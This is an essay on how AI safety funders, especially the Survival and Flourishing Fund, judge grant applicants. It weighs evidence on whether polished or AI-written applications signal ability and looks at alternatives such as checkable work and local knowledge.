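Applicants have complained more about delay and uncertainty than about who wins. AI Safety Support, a charity for people entering the field, had received grants from both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. The person who decided to close it said a core reason was that they did not want to apply for funding again. While waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, they had lost sleep over when to send another reminder, because they did not want to seem pushy to the people deciding whether they kept their job. They had since heard from others with similar experiences, including some who had won funding more than once and then given up on their projects or left the field.

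They wanted fixed rounds with firm decision dates. A grantmaker objected that some of the fund's most valuable grants need a very quick answer, while other applications take a long time to assess. A single deadline would make the easy cases wait longer than necessary and force the fund to reject some promising but difficult ones.

They also asked why Lightspeed Grants, which had kept applicants well informed, had not run another round. Habryka, whose team organised it, answered that the first round distributed about $10 million but took around eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators. He thought his team would need about $500,000 a year to keep running rounds.

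Long, uncertain waits favour groups with savings, other donors, or a high tolerance for stress. These have little to do with how good the work is, but they make it easier to keep applying, and groups that keep applying get better at applying.

The former head of AI Safety Support has recommended this kind of practice in career advice. They describe applying for jobs as a skill of its own, and think people often gain more from practising on real applications than from a few more hours of study in their field. They argue that employers usually reject people for failing to demonstrate an ability, even if they have it. The advice is probably good for the individual. But if it also holds for grants, it supports Mowshowitz's worry, because an hour spent on applications would improve a researcher's chances of funding more than an hour of research.

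The feedback rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may widen the gap between groups that are good at raising money and those that are not. SFF says it gives feedback only to applicants who win a recommendation in a round, so the groups that need advice most get none. It generally does not track what grantees do afterwards, although the organisation that pays out the money may ask for reports. When a group applies again, recommenders may have to rely largely on its own account of what it did with the last grant.

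Some recommenders help applicants informally. In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Clark described applying to SFF in April 2026 from a small town in Michigan, with no contacts in EA. Clark had to form a company to apply, was turned down by an online bank, and filled out the wrong version of a long form before starting again. Liron Shapira, one of that year's recommenders, had publicly offered to tell applicants whether their descriptions made sense. Shapira told Clark the description was too abstract, and Clark rewrote it before the deadline.

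Clark concluded that the real barrier was knowing about SFF at all, partly because Clark misread the 95% figure as the share of applicants who get speculation grants. The figure can't support that conclusion, but Clark's experience does a little, since Clark had heard of the fund only through a newsletter. Shapira's offer was open to applicants without connections, which makes it fairer than a private word with a friend. It improved Clark's description of the project but didn't change the project itself.

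## Does a polished application say anything about ability?

"Beware polished pitches" could mean that polish carries no information about an applicant's ability, that it is a bad sign, or that rewarding it changes how applicants behave. A funder who thinks polish is uninformative should ignore it, and one who thinks it is a bad sign should mark the application down. A funder who worries about incentives may want to give polish a little less weight than the evidence supports.

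### A claim about two rates

Suppose 100 people apply for grants and 30 of them can do the work. If 70% of the able applicants and 30% of the rest send polished applications, each group sends 21. Half of the polished applications then come from able people, much better than the 30% a funder would get by choosing at random. If the rates are 40% and 60% instead, 12 able applicants and 42 others send polished applications. Only 22% of the polished applications then come from able people, and the funder would do better to pick from the rough ones.

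| Able applicants who are polished | Other applicants who are polished | Share of polished applicants who are able | Share of rough applicants who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |

The warning is therefore a claim about two rates, and testing it requires measuring both. Mowshowitz gave no figures, and SFF would struggle to supply any because it generally does not track what grantees do after receiving grants.

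People who understand a problem well usually find it easier to explain, so clear writing can be a sign of clear thinking. But a weak group can hire a good writer, and some able people hate asking for money. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that applying for grants is especially unpleasant for the creative and nerdy people who do much of the best work.

Rewarding polish can do harm even when polish is a sign of ability. Suppose the rates again start at 70% and 30%, but weak applicants notice what the funder likes and hire writers until half of them have polished applications. The polished applications now come from 21 able applicants and 35 others, so the able share falls from 50% to 37.5%. That is still better than the 30% expected from choosing at random, so marking polish down would be a mistake. But the funder has made polish a weaker sign of ability, and 14 applicants have paid for writing that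 didn't improve their work.

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) analysed this kind of problem mathematically in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. They concluded that a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than it seems to merit, because people then have less reason to manipulate it. A funder following this advice would still reward polish, but by less. The funder needs to commit beforehand because polish is still real evidence once the applications arrive, and it will be tempting to make full use of it. This is the version of the warning closest to Mowshowitz's own complaint about funders who pay for things that look right.

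### Promotional language and review scores

In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured one kind of polish in grant proposals. They counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science, and in 3,210 proposals from one university to two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

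At Novo Nordisk, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for the proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most. These estimates adjust for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and other differences. A proposal's readability made little or no difference.

Proposals with more promotional words showed some signs of better work. They tended to cite unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of novelty. Among the funded projects, those whose proposals had 2% promotional words led to papers in journals with an average impact factor of about 8.6, compared with 6.9 for those with 1%. (A journal's impact factor reflects how often other papers cite its articles.) But the novelty score did not predict who won a Novo Nordisk grant, so novelty of this kind probably doesn't explain why reviewers favoured the promotional proposals.

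These are correlations, and researchers with strong results may simply feel entitled to use stronger words. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words with neutral ones, and a language model rated most of the altered proposals as less positive. No grant reviewer saw the altered versions.

The results are some evidence against treating self-promotion as a bad sign, but they may not apply to AI safety. The Novo Nordisk applicants were scientists whose results appear in journals, while many SFF applicants do policy work, run training programmes or study problems that few journals cover. Nobody has checked whether promotional language is associated with good work among these SFF applicants.

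Li and Agha studied the broader question of whether reviewers can pick out the best work from proposals. Their 2015 study, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces with notes, covered 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Better review scores predicted better results. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations.

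Li and Agha also tested whether reviewers were just rewarding skill at writing proposals. They reasoned that previous NIH grant winners would have more of this skill, so if it explained the link between scores and results, that link should weaken once they controlled for earlier grants. The link barely changed. This is reassuring about NIH, though past success is a crude measure of writing skill.

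Reviewers did much worse at choosing between good proposals. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, roughly the range where NIH now has to choose. Scores explained only about 1% of the differences in citations. If you took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited one would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could identify the top fifth of proposals and then choose among them by lottery.

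Reviewers also disagree with each other. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found only moderate agreement. From earlier studies of single reviewers, they calculated that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application for good reliability.

SFF has had between six and twelve recommenders in a round, but they have not all studied every application closely, and one enthusiastic recommender is enough for a grant. Recommenders also agree far less than medical researchers do about what counts as success. They can probably reject hopeless applications, as Mowshowitz said he could. But the NIH results give little reason to trust fine distinctions between good applications, and presentation could easily decide the outcome among those.

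### When AI does the writing

Good writing used to take time or skill, which is partly why it could reveal something about the writer. AI tools now let people produce it with very little of either. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this affected job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire workers for short jobs. They used data on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an AI model score a large share of the applications on nine criteria. Five measured how closely the applicant had tailored the text to the job, and the other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone.

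Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, raising the score by one standard deviation helped an applicant get hired as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Workers with higher scores were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to care about the score. Employers responded to the tailoring. The four general points, including clear English and professional tone, had no statistically significant effect on whom they hired.

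The advantage had shrunk to about $15 by 2024, and a high score no longer predicted a good result. Time spent on the application still did, but employers couldn't see that. Among people who used the website's own AI writing tool, those who spent less time tended to get higher scores.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learned nothing from written applications. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Tailored writing had been a sign of ability, and AI made it uninformative.

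Grant applications differ from these short notes, which took about a minute and a half on average to write before ChatGPT. A funder can also call the applicant or look at earlier work, whereas a worker's visible record on Freelancer.com revealed very little about ability. But the same thing could easily happen to the parts of a grant application that AI writes well, such as a familiar account of how the work will do good.

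The best evidence that polish can be a bad sign comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which examined about two million scientific papers posted online before peer review. Among papers with no detectable AI help, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. The study found the same reversal for promotional language, and for complex writing when it used reviewers' scores at a large machine learning conference instead of publication.

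A funder might therefore be right to distrust elaborate prose that looks AI-written. It would be wrong to extend this distrust to clear prose, because Kusumegi and colleagues measured nearly the opposite. AI help is also not a bad sign in itself. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 articles on health informatics, argues that such help is not simply a sign of weaker scholarship.

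AI-assisted writing is now common in grant applications. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) classified about 20% of the 2026 project summaries in one Japanese grant category as AI-generated. In the United States, *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that showed more AI involvement with proposals by the same researchers that showed less. It used confidential NIH and NSF applications from two universities, including rejected ones, and all grants the two agencies announced publicly.

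At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. Projects with more AI involvement also produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited ones. At NSF, AI involvement had no clear link to either funding or papers.

At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to what the agency had recently funded. The wording alone doesn't seem to explain this, because older summaries were about as similar to funded work after the researchers had an AI rewrite them. The ideas themselves had probably become more alike. Qian speculated to Northwestern University, in *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), that reviewers may prefer safe projects that will yield several papers, and that AI helps applicants match that preference. If he is right, AI could speed up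 the drift towards familiar work that Mowshowitz described in AI safety.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) predicts an arms race in which polish reveals less and less about ability while reviewers go on rewarding it. It also points out that AI reduces the disadvantage for people who write badly or in a second language. For them, a polished application may reveal an ability that poor English used to hide.

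At least one evaluator of AI safety grants has started to count "LLM smell" (text that reads as if a language model wrote it) against an application. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, which concerns research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, also treats it as a warning sign in an applicant's essays and papers, but less so in computer code. This is understandable, since a funder can't easily tell whether the AI supplied only the wording or the ideas as well. But the evaluator admits that the rule makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a compelling application, and sees no way around this.

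Applicants can also learn to avoid the penalty. In the case where 40% of able applicants and 60% of the rest are polished, a funder does better with rough applications. But if the funder announces this and all 42 weak polished applicants roughen their text, the able share of the rough applications falls from 39% to 20%. The 12 polished applicants left are all able people who never heard about the rule. Roughness is even easier to fake than polish, and insiders will be the first to hear that a funder likes it.

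### Evidence that is harder to fake

Mowshowitz's alternative was to rely on the evidence he trusted most in 2024, either a trusted person's word or work he could check. He called this "a single, very hard to fake signal".

Finished work that a funder can check can be very strong evidence of ability. Suppose 12 of the 30 able applicants have such work, and only one of the other 70 does. Then 12 of the 13 applicants with finished work, or 92%, are able. But the other 18 able applicants have none, perhaps because they are young or nobody has ever paid them to do the work. A funder who insisted on finished work would rarely back a weak applicant but would miss most of the able ones.

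An applicant's sacrifices can also be hard to fake. Mowshowitz was especially keen on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and given up what looked like most of his wealth to keep his right to criticise the company. Few people would do that to impress a donor, so it is strong evidence of sincerity, though weaker evidence of forecasting skill. Mowshowitz also took part in the group's wargame before recommending the group to other donors.

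Relying on a trusted person's recommendation is quicker than assessing finished work, but it favours applicants with the right connections. Mowshowitz asked himself whether this created a problem of insiders and outsiders and answered "Oh, hell yes". He did not know how to solve it under SFF's structure.

Research on NIH suggests that insiders are biased but that their knowledge is still worth having. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined reviewers who had cited an applicant's research in their own, which suggests that they worked on closely related problems. These reviewers were better at recognising good projects in their area, but they also favoured projects in that area. Excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*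 (2017). Li warned that the bias could still discourage newcomers from entering the field, which would not show up in a comparison of funded projects. Citing someone's work is also a much more distant tie than friendship, so the result only loosely supports relying on friends' recommendations.

AI writing may make the insider problem worse. Kusumegi and colleagues warned that as prose becomes less useful for judging work, reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. To avoid this, funders have to spend time on unknown applicants, and many don't have that time. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications. Some great ideas were turned down because the people running the programme couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them.

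Mowshowitz gave extra weight to groups that other funders would find hard to judge, and therefore less to famous ones such as METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. He was confident that donors should support MIRI's staff in whatever they thought best. But MIRI needed more than his whole budget, and other donors could by then easily understand its cause.

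This makes sense for one recommender with limited money, but it depends on guessing what other funders will do. If every funder leaves the famous groups to the others, good ones could run short of money. Being hard to judge is also not evidence that a group is good, so the extra weight helps only if the funder has some other reason to think it is.

### Giving without waiting for a pitch

In his advice to donors, that other reason is usually what he calls local knowledge. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that the best places to give are those where a donor knows something others don't, such as that a neighbour or colleague is doing excellent work. The harder it is for others to see the work's value, the more excited the donor should be, because it is less likely that anyone else will fund it.

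He also warned about adverse selection, in which the options left over may be worse than they look because others have already taken the good ones. This is the most plausible way for polish to become a bad sign. Suppose other funders investigate all the applicants with polished applications in the earlier example, and support 18 of the 21 able ones and three of the 21 weak ones. Only three of the remaining 21, or 14%, are able. Among the 58 rough applicants, whom nobody has investigated, nine are able, or 16%. A donor who comes late should therefore ask why an impressive group still needs money. The reason is often innocent, especially when there are more good applicants than available grants, as Mowshowitz found in 2024 and 2025.

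Mowshowitz also wanted donors to give unconditional grants to people they trust. He argued that people who must regularly justify their work to funders will start choosing work that is easy to justify. His own blog exists because anonymous donors support him without trying to influence what he writes, so he has direct experience of such grants and a reason to think well of them. Donors may trust the wrong person, and these grants are even harder for outsiders to get than ordinary ones because there is no application to send.

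Mowshowitz suggested basing grants partly on what people have already done. If donors regularly rewarded good work after the fact, people would have a reason to do the work instead of writing a good proposal for it. But this doesn't help someone who can't afford to work unpaid first, and he reported in 2024 that there was little enthusiasm for rewarding past work on the necessary scale.

Mowshowitz also advised donors not to insist on being the last resort, and not to make trusted groups prove their value again every year. Donors who ask only what their next dollar will achieve end up rewarding groups that put their most important work at risk, because the next dollar appears to do the most good there. A careful group that protects its core work seems to need the money less urgently.

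Two sections in the 2025 edition of Mowshowitz's guide have titles that sound related to his warning about pitches. One of them, "A Note To Charities", is mostly practical. He offered to correct errors and to remove any group that asked, but said he usually couldn't debate his assessments or consider new groups. He left out groups that he thought were a poor use of further donations, without naming them. He also left out groups for lack of time or at their own request, so donors can't assume he judged a missing group unfavorably. Elsewhere in the guide, he admitted that the person he listed as a group's leader was sometimes just whoever handled its fundraising.

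"Beware Becoming a Fundraising Target" is about what happens to donors once people know they have money to give. Mowshowitz thought this could damage their friendships and make it hard for them to get honest information, so he considered it very important that Tallinn had handed his decisions to SFF. Donors could also lose local knowledge, because they learn which colleagues do good work through ordinary conversation, and that stops working if every conversation might be a pitch.

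Delegating the decision solves this but gives up some of the donor's knowledge, and Mowshowitz was wary of leaving too much to large institutions, including those of EA. He recommended that donors compare notes with individuals they trust, especially if they work at AI companies. These conversations can reveal doubts that would never appear in an application, but nearly all the participants are insiders.
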